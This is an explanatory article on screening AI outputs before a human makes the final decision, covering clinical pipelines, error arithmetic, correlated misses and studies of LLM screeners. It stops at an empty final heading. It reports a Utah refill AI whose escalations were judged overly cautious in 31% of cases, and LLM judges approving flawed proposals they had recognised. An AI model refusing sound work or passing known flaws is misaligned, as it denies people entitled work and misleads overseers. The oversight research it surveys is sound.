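# Screening AI outputs before a person makes the final decision

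## What does it mean to screen AI outputs before a person decides?

Screening an AI output means checking it before it reaches the person or group who makes the final decision, called the *final judge*. The *screener*, which does the checking, may be a simple rule, a second AI model or a human specialist. The final judge may be a doctor, a content moderator, a programmer or a paid rater of AI answers. Organisations screen outputs where AI systems produce more work than people can examine from scratch, or work that those people find hard to judge.

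Suppose an AI system listens to a clinic visit and drafts an order for the full dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient is 84 and has failing kidneys, so the drug may build up in the blood and cause serious bleeding. Before the draft reaches the doctor, a program compares the dose with the latest kidney test and finds a mismatch. A pharmacist opens the patient's record, agrees that the dose is too high and attaches a note proposing a lower one. The doctor, who has a few minutes to decide, reads the draft and the note, then signs, edits or discards the order.

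Both halves of this chain exist. Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic health records, sells a tool that suggests orders based on the conversation in the room. MedTech Dive reported that clinicians must review the suggestions before the orders go through, and Epic's *AI for Clinicians* page says the tool queues orders for the clinician to verify, edit and sign. For the screening half, *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a program that flags doubtful anticoagulant orders at three South Korean hospitals. Pharmacists see the flags on a dashboard and decide which to raise with the prescriber. Those orders came from the hospitals' ordinary prescribing, not an AI system. The same program could screen an AI's orders, though the mistakes would probably differ.

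### What a screen can do with an output

A screen can block an output, hide part of it, mark its problems or route it to someone else.

An AI can often revise an output that has been blocked. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, put a gate between six AI agents and a simulated radiology record. When the gate blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry twice. In one case, a CT scan had shown a blood clot in the lung, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had told the treating doctor. The agent was about to file a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray under the CT scan, listed as already communicated. A reader could have concluded that the doctor knew the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination, and the agent removed the statement and requested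 that someone communicate the clot in person. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar process for drugs. If an auditing agent identifies a recommended drug as banned, the clinical AI has to look for another, and the system declines to answer when no safe option remains.

A screen can also withhold part of an output and show the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave human raters the web searches and quotations that an AI fact-checker had collected, but withheld its reasoning, verdict and confidence. On the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, raters with this evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters with no help. Versions that added the AI's reasoning or verdict brought no significant gain. Selective prediction withholds whole predictions where they are unlikely to help.

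Marking leaves the output intact and adds a warning. The Korean dashboard, for example, showed pharmacists the reason for each alert, either the broken rule or the predicted risk. An AI critic also marks an output when it writes out the errors it finds in another model's answer.

Routing determines whether a person reviews an output. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict wherever its confidence exceeded 0.62 and sent the other 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. A single screen can also combine several actions. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) sets out rules for an AI system that drafts prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine. If a draft combines incompatible herbs or exceeds a maximum dose, the rules block it and require the system to write a new one. They also flag drafts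 for human review if the patient is under 14 or over 70.

### Who screens, and why the final judge may know less

The simplest screener is a fixed rule, such as a maximum dose. A classifier is a statistical model trained on past cases to estimate how likely an output is to be flawed. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read an output together with its sources and look for contradictions that nobody wrote a rule for. Human specialists know the case and local practice, but they are the slowest and most expensive screeners.

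Real screens often combine these methods. The Korean program used 44 rules about the patient, such as age, weight and kidney function, and 1,129 rules about drug interactions, along with a classifier. Jeong and colleagues trained the classifier mainly on 75,200 past orders to predict whether a pharmacist would step in. If an order broke a rule, the program set its risk to 1. Otherwise, it used the classifier's estimate. Pharmacists did their review after both checks.

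Rules and AI models miss different errors. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) reports a small test with 24 files of evidence about computer networks, each with one planted defect, such as an outdated snapshot. Two AI verifiers, both built on small models, accepted all 24. A rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six clean files. The comparison favors the checker because the researchers had written it for exactly the four kinds of defect they planted. The system's ordinary rules, which did not cover those defects, had let every file through. In the radiology simulation, the language model did help. Without either safeguard, 19.4% of the agents' attempts put at least one high-severity error into the record. Rules lowered this to 16.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and adding a language model to check whatever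 passed the rules lowered it to 13.2%.

The law can give the final decision to someone other than the most expert person. In the anticoagulant case, the pharmacist probably knows more about dosing than the doctor, but the doctor decides because the law requires it. US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) designed their system around the same constraint. The AI interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan, then a physician who was not part of the conversation edits the draft, approves it or follows up directly.

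Cost and volume also reduce the expertise applied at the last step. China's hospital standards make pharmacists the primary reviewers of prescriptions, and according to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, growing numbers of outpatient prescriptions leave them little time for each. The problem is worse when AI produces the work. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a way to check AI-produced research results on the assumption that nobody can read every file in a reasonable time. Automated records direct the responsible person to claims that the checking tools refute or disagree about. This triage will not flag a claim that every tool misreads in the same way.

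Finally, the judge may lack the competence to assess the AI's work. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right more often than its human raters, who averaged 75.1% on the full set of sentences. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also describes agents that work outside their reviewer's field, or faster than the reviewer can read.

### Scalable oversight

Research on this last problem, how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, is called *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016 as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI. Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Some researchers at Google DeepMind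 prefer "amplified oversight" for this second problem, where people lack ability rather than attention, because "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of outputs. Experiments deliberately recreate this gap in ability. In a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers described a "sandwich" in which the human raters are weaker fact-checkers than their AI assistant, and the assistant is weaker than expert fact-checkers. The aim is to raise the raters to the experts' level with the assistant's help. In another method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses weaker, partial human judgements to estimate an AI system's performance on tasks beyond any single expert. All such methods depend on how the judge treats the AI system, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people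 who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using these protocols in production.

### Counting a screen's errors

Suppose an AI system drafts 100 orders, of which 10 are flawed, and the screen stops 20 of the 100.

| | Screen stops it | Screen lets it through | Total |
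|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed output | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound output | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *catch rate*, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of flawed outputs that the screen detects, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The 2 flawed orders that get through are *false passes*. The 12 sound orders that the screen stops are *false rejections*; if the screen only marks outputs, they are called false alarms. *Positive predictive value* is the share of the screen's flags that are correct, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The *residual flaw share* is the share of orders reaching the doctor that are flawed, here 2 of 80, or 2.5%, down from 10% before screening.

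Catch rate and positive predictive value can differ widely. At the hospital where Jeong and colleagues developed their screen, pharmacists reviewed 466 orders and found 12 that needed intervention. The program had raised 88 alerts, which included all 12, so its catch rate was 100% and its positive predictive value was 13.6%. (With only 12 flawed orders, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate extends down to 73.5%.) Much of the gap arises because flaws are rare. If the screen in the table stopped the same proportions of flawed and sound orders, but only 1 order in 100 were flawed, it would stop 8 flawed orders and 132 sound ones out of 1,000, and its positive predictive value would fall from 40% to under 6%.

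The harm from a false rejection depends on what happens next. In the radiology simulation, between 64% and 68% of blocks were unnecessary, so the positive predictive value, which Eminovic and colleagues call "block precision", was about a third. The agents could revise and try again, and the researchers detected no drop in the share of tasks they completed properly. The same error rate would do more harm if the screen discarded outputs for good or took up a pharmacist's time with each flag.

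None of these figures covers the doctor, who makes the final decision. The two false passes in the table do harm only if the doctor signs them. That depends partly on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, and omission errors, where a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Signing the full anticoagulant dose with the kidney result in plain view is a commission error, while never opening the result because no alert appeared is an omission error. Screening creates new opportunities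 for omission errors, since a doctor can easily read a missing flag as approval.

### Filters for users, and systems in which no person decides

Many AI products use end-user filters, which check outputs before they reach a customer or patient. These filters protect the recipient but do not help a person decide whether the output is right. In the system of Vedadi and colleagues, for example, a separate guardrail agent checks each reply during the patient interview and removes individual medical advice before the patient reads it. The draft diagnosis and plan go to a physician, who makes the final decision, but nothing screens them before the physician sees them.

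A pipeline can also start with a person making every final decision and later drop that requirement. In Utah, a company called Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI chatbot handles prescription refills. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the plan was for doctors to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, which come from the company's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the doctors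 considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. In the second phase, the company will check a 10% sample.

A second Utah pilot, for new acne prescriptions, proceeds the same way. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, and for the next 500 the AI issues prescriptions alone while a physician reviews them daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A doctor who reads the prescription that evening can still correct it, but the patient may already have the drug, so the doctor is auditing a decision the software made. In the radiology simulation, too, no person made the final decision. Outputs that passed the screen went into the record unsigned, so the 13.2% error rate measures only the performance of the agents and their screen.

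## When does adding a screen improve the final decision?

A screen helps when it stops flawed outputs that the final judge would have approved. It does harm when it stops sound outputs or makes the judge less likely to notice the flaws that remain. Simple arithmetic shows when the help outweighs the harm.

### What reaches the judge

Let *p* be the share of the AI's outputs that are flawed, *s* the screen's catch rate, and *f* its false rejection rate, meaning the share of sound outputs that it stops. Of all outputs, p(1 − s) are flawed and pass the screen, while (1 − p)(1 − f) are sound and pass. The residual flaw share is therefore:

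p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 20 of 100 outputs are flawed (p = 20%), a screen that stops 80% of flawed outputs (s = 80%) and 10% of sound ones (f = 10%) will stop 16 flawed outputs and 8 sound ones. The judge then receives 4 flawed and 72 sound outputs, so the flawed share falls from 20% to 5.3%.

The share of flawed outputs among those that pass falls only if the screen stops flawed outputs at a higher rate than sound ones. Stopping half of all outputs at random would leave 10 flawed and 40 sound, so the share would still be 20%. The share can also rise when no more flawed outputs get through. If f, the rate at which the screen stops sound outputs, rose from 10% to 50%, the same 4 flawed outputs would pass with only 40 sound ones, and the share would be 9.1%. Comparing two screens therefore requires the number of flawed outputs that pass as well as the share.

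### The break-even point

Let *j* be the share of flaws that the judge catches when working without a screen, and *j′* the share that the judge catches among flaws that have already passed one. Without a screen, 1 − j of all flaws survive to the final decision. With a screen, a flaw survives only if both the screen and the judge miss it, so the surviving share is (1 − s)(1 − j′). Fewer flaws survive if:

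(1 − s)(1 − j′) < 1 − j, or equivalently j′ > (j − s) / (1 − s)

Suppose a weak screen catches 30% of flaws and the judge alone catches 60%. Out of 100 flawed outputs, the judge alone would miss 40. The screen stops 30 and passes 70, so the judge has to catch at least 30 of those 70, about 43%, to keep the number missed from rising above 40. If the judge still catches 60%, 28 flaws get through, but if the judge relaxes and catches 30%, 49 get through, which is more than without the screen.

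When the screen catches more flaws than the judge would alone, (j − s) is negative and the condition always holds. Even if the judge then approved everything unread, fewer flaws would get through than before the screen was added. A screen can therefore make the final decision worse only when it catches fewer flaws than the judge would alone.

Judges may check less carefully because someone else has already checked or because flaws have become rare, as later sections discuss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models another problem, in which a person treats an AI's signal as independent even though it rests partly on evidence they already have, and so counts the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI leaves the person worse off than no AI would, but a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double counting. A doctor makes this mistake by reading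 a normal kidney test and then treating the lack of a warning from the screen, which relies on the same test, as a second opinion.

The judge's catch rate, j′, can also go up, since a judge who receives 76 outputs instead of 100 has almost a third more time for each. But j′ may fall even if the judge works exactly as before, because the flaws that pass the screen may be the hardest to see.

### Flaws that both the screen and the judge miss

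Suppose an AI system's drafts contain 20 flaws. Ten are obvious, such as a dose above the legal maximum, and ten are subtle, such as a dose that is wrong only in light of an old note in the patient's record. The screen catches all the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones. The judge catches 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones.

The screen and the judge each catch half of the 20 flaws when working alone. If their errors were independent, the screen would leave 10 flaws and the judge would catch 5 of those. But the 10 flaws that pass the screen are all subtle, and the judge catches only one. Nine flaws survive, compared with 10 without the screen. The judge's catch rate drops from 50% to 10%, with no change in skill or effort. If the screen had instead caught only the 10 subtle flaws, its catch rate would still have been 50%, but only one flaw would have survived.

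Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. They studied pairs of language models judging the same false claims, but the mathematics holds for any two checkers. If the checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)] √[m₂(1 − m₂)]

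If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the probability that both checkers miss a flaw is m₁m₂. In the example above, both miss rates are 50% and ρ is 0.8, so both checkers miss 25% + 20% = 45% of flaws, or 9 in 20. Correlation matters even more when the checkers are accurate. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, both miss 0.5% of flaws if their errors are independent, but 5% if the weaker checker also misses everything the better one misses.

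Breast cancer screening offers a real case, because researchers can compare an AI's verdict and a radiologist's verdict on the same scans. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran an AI model called Mirai on 114,229 old mammograms that radiologists had already read in ordinary practice. In 864 cases, the patient received a cancer diagnosis within a year. At one setting, the AI missed 223 of these cancers and the radiologists missed 148. If the misses had been independent, about 38 cancers would have escaped both. In fact 82 did, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3. (Gorbett and colleagues measured about 0.25 between the text answers of pairs of language models.)

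The radiologists caught 90% of the cancers that the AI also caught, but only 63% of those it missed. If a hospital let the AI pull out suspicious scans and then tested its radiologists on the rest, their catch rate would fall from 83% to 63%, even though the radiologists themselves had not changed. The second check would still be worth having, because the AI and radiologists together would miss 82 cancers, far fewer than the 148 the radiologists missed alone.

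Since overlap matters so much, the best way to improve a screen may be to make it better at catching the flaws that the judge finds difficult, even if they are rare. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) illustrates this with a tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a human reader. The figures are invented but realistic in size. In the example, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult. The reader misses 14% of the easy cancers that the tool marks and 18% of those it doesn't, so the tool makes little difference. For difficult cancers, the reader misses 40% of those marked and 90% of those unmarked.

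Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. If the tool missed a tenth as many easy cancers, this would fall to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are a ninth as common, would bring it down to 17.1%. Even if the tool never missed a cancer, the figure would be 16.6%, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the tool has correctly marked. The calculation assumes the reader's behaviour stays the same, but Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may come to rely on a better tool and pay less attention.

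### Why independence is a poor default

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, recount that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such programs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proposed that programs with no shared code still fail on the same inputs because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

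The same logic applies to a human judge behind an AI screen. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that human reviewers still add something because people and AI models learn from different data by different processes, and so have different weaknesses. As evidence, it cites images altered to fool AI classifiers, which reliably defeat the classifiers but affect people much less strongly, and only under severe time limits. This is a reason to expect less overlap between a person and a machine than between two similar machines, though the mammograms show that some overlap remains.

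Adding more screens of the same kind does little to reduce the errors they share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that k reviewers whose biases have correlation ρ are equivalent to k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent reviewers. Twelve reviewers with a correlation of 0.9 therefore remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors do average out, so the panel's verdicts are more consistent than a single member's but almost as biased. Ghanem and Al-Bander reach a similar limit for AI auditors. If all the auditors miss the same 10% of flaws, at least 10% will escape however many auditors an organisation adds.

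### Requiring two approvals or one

Judging a screen requires counting the sound outputs it rejects as well as the flaws that survive. The arithmetic so far has counted only the flaws, and by that measure the best screen is one that blocks everything. The standard model of this trade-off comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986), which examines how an organisation's structure affects the mistakes it makes when fallible people choose among projects.

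They compared two structures. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if two reviewers approve it in turn. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either can accept it. A screen that blocks outputs before a judge sees them forms a hierarchy, because an output has to pass both the screen and the judge. If a reviewer looked afresh at each blocked output and could approve it, the structure would be a polyarchy.

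*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) sets out the simplest version, in which projects are either good or bad and reviewers tell each other only whether they approve. If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability *q*, a hierarchy, which requires both approvals, approves it with probability q², and a polyarchy, which requires only one, approves it with probability q(2 − q). The table applies these formulas to reviewers who each approve 90% of sound outputs and 20% of flawed ones, and adds a two-out-of-three vote.

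| Rule | Sound outputs approved | Flawed outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 99% | 36% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 97% | 10% |

The hierarchy and the polyarchy differ only on outputs the two reviewers disagree about, which the hierarchy rejects and the polyarchy accepts. So the choice depends on whether approving those outputs would do more good than harm overall. With 100 outputs, 20 of them flawed, the reviewers would disagree on about 14.4 sound outputs and 6.4 flawed ones. Requiring both approvals is then better if approving a flawed output does more than 2.25 times (14.4 / 6.4) as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

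The same ratio determines whether requiring a second approval is better than using a single reviewer. Of the outputs the first reviewer approved, the second would block 7.2 sound ones and 3.2 flawed ones, which again gives a ratio of 2.25. If only 1% of outputs were flawed, the second reviewer would block about 56 sound outputs for every flawed one. A screen for rare flaws is therefore worthwhile only if it is very accurate or the flaws are very harmful.

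These results take the reviewers' strictness as given. The discussion-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) also lets reviewers choose how strict to be. Reviewers in a hierarchy can be more lenient, since a project needs a second approval anyway. In a polyarchy, reviewers become stricter, because nobody will check what they accept and another reviewer has already rejected some of the projects they see. A worse pool of projects favours the hierarchy when strictness is fixed, but letting reviewers adjust it can reverse this. In one worked example, the polyarchy does better whenever most projects are bad, because each reviewer blocks the bad ones and a good project gets a second chance.

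The model also assumes that reviewers err independently. If their errors on flawed outputs had a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers who both had to approve an output would let through 12% of flawed outputs instead of 4%. Sah and Stiglitz showed that if errors are independent, a large enough arrangement of mediocre reviewers makes almost perfect decisions, so only the cost of reviewing limits accuracy. But *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that when errors are correlated, some error remains in majority votes however large the committee is.

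Mixed arrangements can still improve on both pure forms. In the table, the two-out-of-three vote approves more sound outputs and fewer flawed ones than a single reviewer does. However, more reviewers have to look at each case, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes in applying this theory to decisions shared by people and machines. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, account for this extra work when they calculate the best number of reviewers.

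### Setting the threshold by cost

Most classifiers score each output, and the operator chooses the cut-off above which the screen rejects it. A lower cut-off raises both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose the score is the probability *r* that an output is flawed, *L* is the harm from approving a flawed output, and *V* is the loss from rejecting a sound one. If nobody checks the output afterwards, the screen should stop it when rL > (1 − r)V, or r > V / (V + L). If approving a flawed output is nine times as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the cut-off is 10%.

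If a judge reviews the outputs that pass the screen and catches 60% of the remaining flaws, a false pass does harm only 40% of the time, and the cut-off rises to about 22% (assuming the judge approves all sound outputs). The operator should use j′, the judge's catch rate on flaws that passed the screen. Using j would make the screen too lenient whenever the remaining flaws are the difficult ones.

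V is small when the AI can revise a stopped output, as the radiology agents could, so a strict screen makes sense. If the screen discards outputs permanently, the operator may never find out how large V is without auditing them.

The rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about one in ten of the outputs scored at 10% should be flawed. Scores are often miscalibrated. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of systems that route work among AI components. Of those about choosing which model should answer a query, 75% reported problems with miscalibrated scores.

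Bernstein and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which the AI clears mammograms with low risk scores and radiologists read only the suspicious ones. Although this screen passes on suspicious cases instead of removing them, the choice of threshold works the same way. Lowering the threshold from a score of 0.20 to 0.05 raises the share of cancers that the AI flags from 74% to 94%, but it also raises the share of cancer-free scans that it flags from 25% to 64%.

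At the lower cut-off, radiologists would have to read 44,093 more scans. These contain 174 more cancers, but radiologists caught only 111 of them in ordinary practice. At that rate, the hospital would pay for about 400 extra readings per additional cancer found, compared with about 250 if radiologists caught all 174.

The researchers chose 0.20 because it maximises Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. They call this cut-off mathematically optimal, but the best cut-off depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. J gives the two rates equal weight, and the data include 131 cancer-free scans for every cancer, so maximising J treats one missed cancer as exactly as bad as 131 false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed cancer worse than that should choose a lower cut-off.

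Bernstein and colleagues chose 0.05 as a point where the total number of missed cancers would not rise. That depends on their assumption, which they call hypothetical, that radiologists with fewer scans to read would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among those scans.

For a group of AI screeners, the threshold is the number that must approve an output. Li and Hai tested how the seriousness of different errors affects this choice, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai set the rules using half of the items and measured the losses on the other half, varying how serious a wrong approval was relative to a wrong rejection. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing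 the number of required approvals according to the seriousness of each error reduced the loss to 52.50, even though the calculation wrongly treated the models' errors as independent. Accounting for the correlations between errors reduced it to 50.77, so over four-fifths of the improvement came from weighing the seriousness of the errors.

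## Which errors get past an AI screener?

AI screeners are fairly good at catching errors they can point to in a text. They are much worse at noticing that something is missing, and they often pass flawed work because it looks careful. Some also reject so much sound work that they undo the benefit of catching errors.

### Missing facts in clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the note that the doctor signs. In three published audits, between 54% and 86% of the scribes' errors were omissions, meaning facts mentioned in the consultation but missing from the note. The usual automated check is a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Researchers call this model an "LLM judge", but it acts as a screener when a doctor makes the decision.

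Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI screeners can find omissions, which required clinical notes with known errors. Public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but all 98 notes the researchers checked differed from the transcript in some important way.

The researchers therefore built their own answer key. A language model listed the facts in each transcript, three AI critics audited the list, and the researchers used it to correct the note. They then made 500 pairs, each matching a correct note with a copy that contained a single error. In 298 pairs the flawed copy lacks one fact, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered statement. Facts were hard to remove because about a third of them appeared in more than one place in the note. Of the attempts to remove a fact completely, 44% failed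 a later check, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

The researchers tried eight versions of a screener, all based on the same GPT model. Some versions checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked each question once or eight times, depending on the version. The main measure was *paired discrimination*, how often the screener rates the flawed note below its correct twin. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

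In practice, a screener has no correct version of the same note for comparison. On single notes, the version of the screener that scored best on paired notes flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two other versions flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the correct notes.

Rewording the prompt, taking more votes and letting a program optimise the prompt mostly made the screener flag more notes of both kinds, or fewer of both. A Gemini model showed the same gap between added and missing content. One version did somewhat better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with omissions and under 4% of the correct ones.

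Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Listing the facts before checking them

If a note wrongly states that a patient takes warfarin, the screener can search the transcript for warfarin and find no mention of it. If the note instead leaves out the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, every sentence in it may still be true, and a screener asked whether anything is missing has nothing specific to look up.

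AbsenceBench, an earlier study of language models, found the same weakness outside medicine. The paper traced it to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of a text to each other, because missing text leaves nothing to attend to. Marking each place where text was missing recovered much of the lost performance, but a screener cannot do this without already knowing where the gaps are.

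Replacing the open question with many specific ones did help. The screener first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues got this to work in two ways.

One method is a pipeline of separate steps. A model lists the facts without seeing the note, and an audit removes weak entries and grades the importance of the rest. The screener then checks whether the note contains each of the remaining facts, of which there are about 38 per note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The other method uses a single prompt, written by an optimisation program, that tells the model to list and check the facts itself and then score the note. Any score below 10 out of 10 counts as a flag.

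| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary versions | 8.3% | 6.5% | not compared here |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost, but it gives the doctor only a number. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so the doctor can check that fact instead of rereading the whole note.

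The list of facts alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement. On 151 held-out pairs, an ordinary screener had a paired discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. Adding the list to its prompt raised this to 0.63, and also asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Giving the ordinary screener more time to reason, without a list, raised it to 0.67.

How the pipeline combines its verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. When the researchers averaged the verdicts, the pipeline caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.1%. When it used the same verdicts but flagged any note that lacked a critical fact, it caught 20.6% at the same false alarm rate.

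Both methods fail when a fact missing from one section still appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's conclusions. The pipeline caught none of 57 such omissions, and the single prompt caught 4, about what its false alarm rate would produce by chance. These omissions can still matter because in 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the full collection, the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a doctor who looked only in the expected section would miss it.

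Looking for missing facts can also weaken the check for invented ones. The pipeline's paired discrimination on added or altered content was 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the best ordinary version and 0.98 for the single prompt. The pipeline scored lower because an invented statement does not remove anything from the list. A clinic using it would need a second screener for invented statements.

Both methods did worse on real notes than in the test. Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 notes, but also 22% of the notes in which an earlier audit had verified no fault. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Real notes leave out many facts, often for good reason. After the researchers lowered the cut-off for the single prompt, it caught 32% of the notes with omissions, with a false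 alarm rate of 5%. No independent clinicians have confirmed that the facts removed in the test belonged in the notes. The test therefore measures whether facts from the transcript are kept in the note, which is a stricter standard than whether the note is good enough for patient care.

### Flaws that look like good practice

A screener can also read the flawed passage, recognise the problem and approve the work anyway. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues studied this in *Tampered ML* (2026), using proposals for machine learning experiments. They reconstructed each proposal from a published paper, then had a language model change one detail so that the experiment no longer supported its claim. The change might give one method more tuning than its rival, or let a model see the data later used to test it. The typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text.

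The researchers removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which left 1,858. Based on a review by people with graduate training in the field, they estimated that 86% of these pairs contained a real and consequential flaw. Reviewers who rejected a pair usually considered the edited design a legitimate alternative, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.

Each model saw both proposals and had to choose the sounder one. It saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, scored 77.9%. An older model, Opus 4.6, was right in about 66% of individual presentations but got only 43% of pairs right in both orders. When a model was right in only one order, that was often the order with the sound proposal first.

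The models' explanations show that they often noticed the flaw. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in one order but picked the flawed proposal when the order was reversed, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. Models also preferred flawed proposals that were more specific, followed common practice or disclosed their weaknesses. In one case, a model acknowledged that a design leaked some information to the method under test, but preferred it because the proposal disclosed the leak.

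Two of the models did better when told that one proposal contained a flaw, and better still when told what type of flaw to look for. As with the clinical notes, a specific question worked better than a general one. But every pair in this test contained a flaw. In a pipeline where most outputs are sound, telling the screener to expect a flaw could lead it to reject more good work, a risk the experiment does not measure.

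Most screeners also judge one output at a time. When models scored each proposal separately, the best model, Opus 5, gave the sound version the higher score 68.8% of the time, counting ties as half. That equals a paired discrimination of 0.69, which is closer to the ordinary screeners' results on omissions than on added content. Even with detailed scoring instructions, separate scoring did worse than side-by-side comparison.

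### When the evidence lies outside the output

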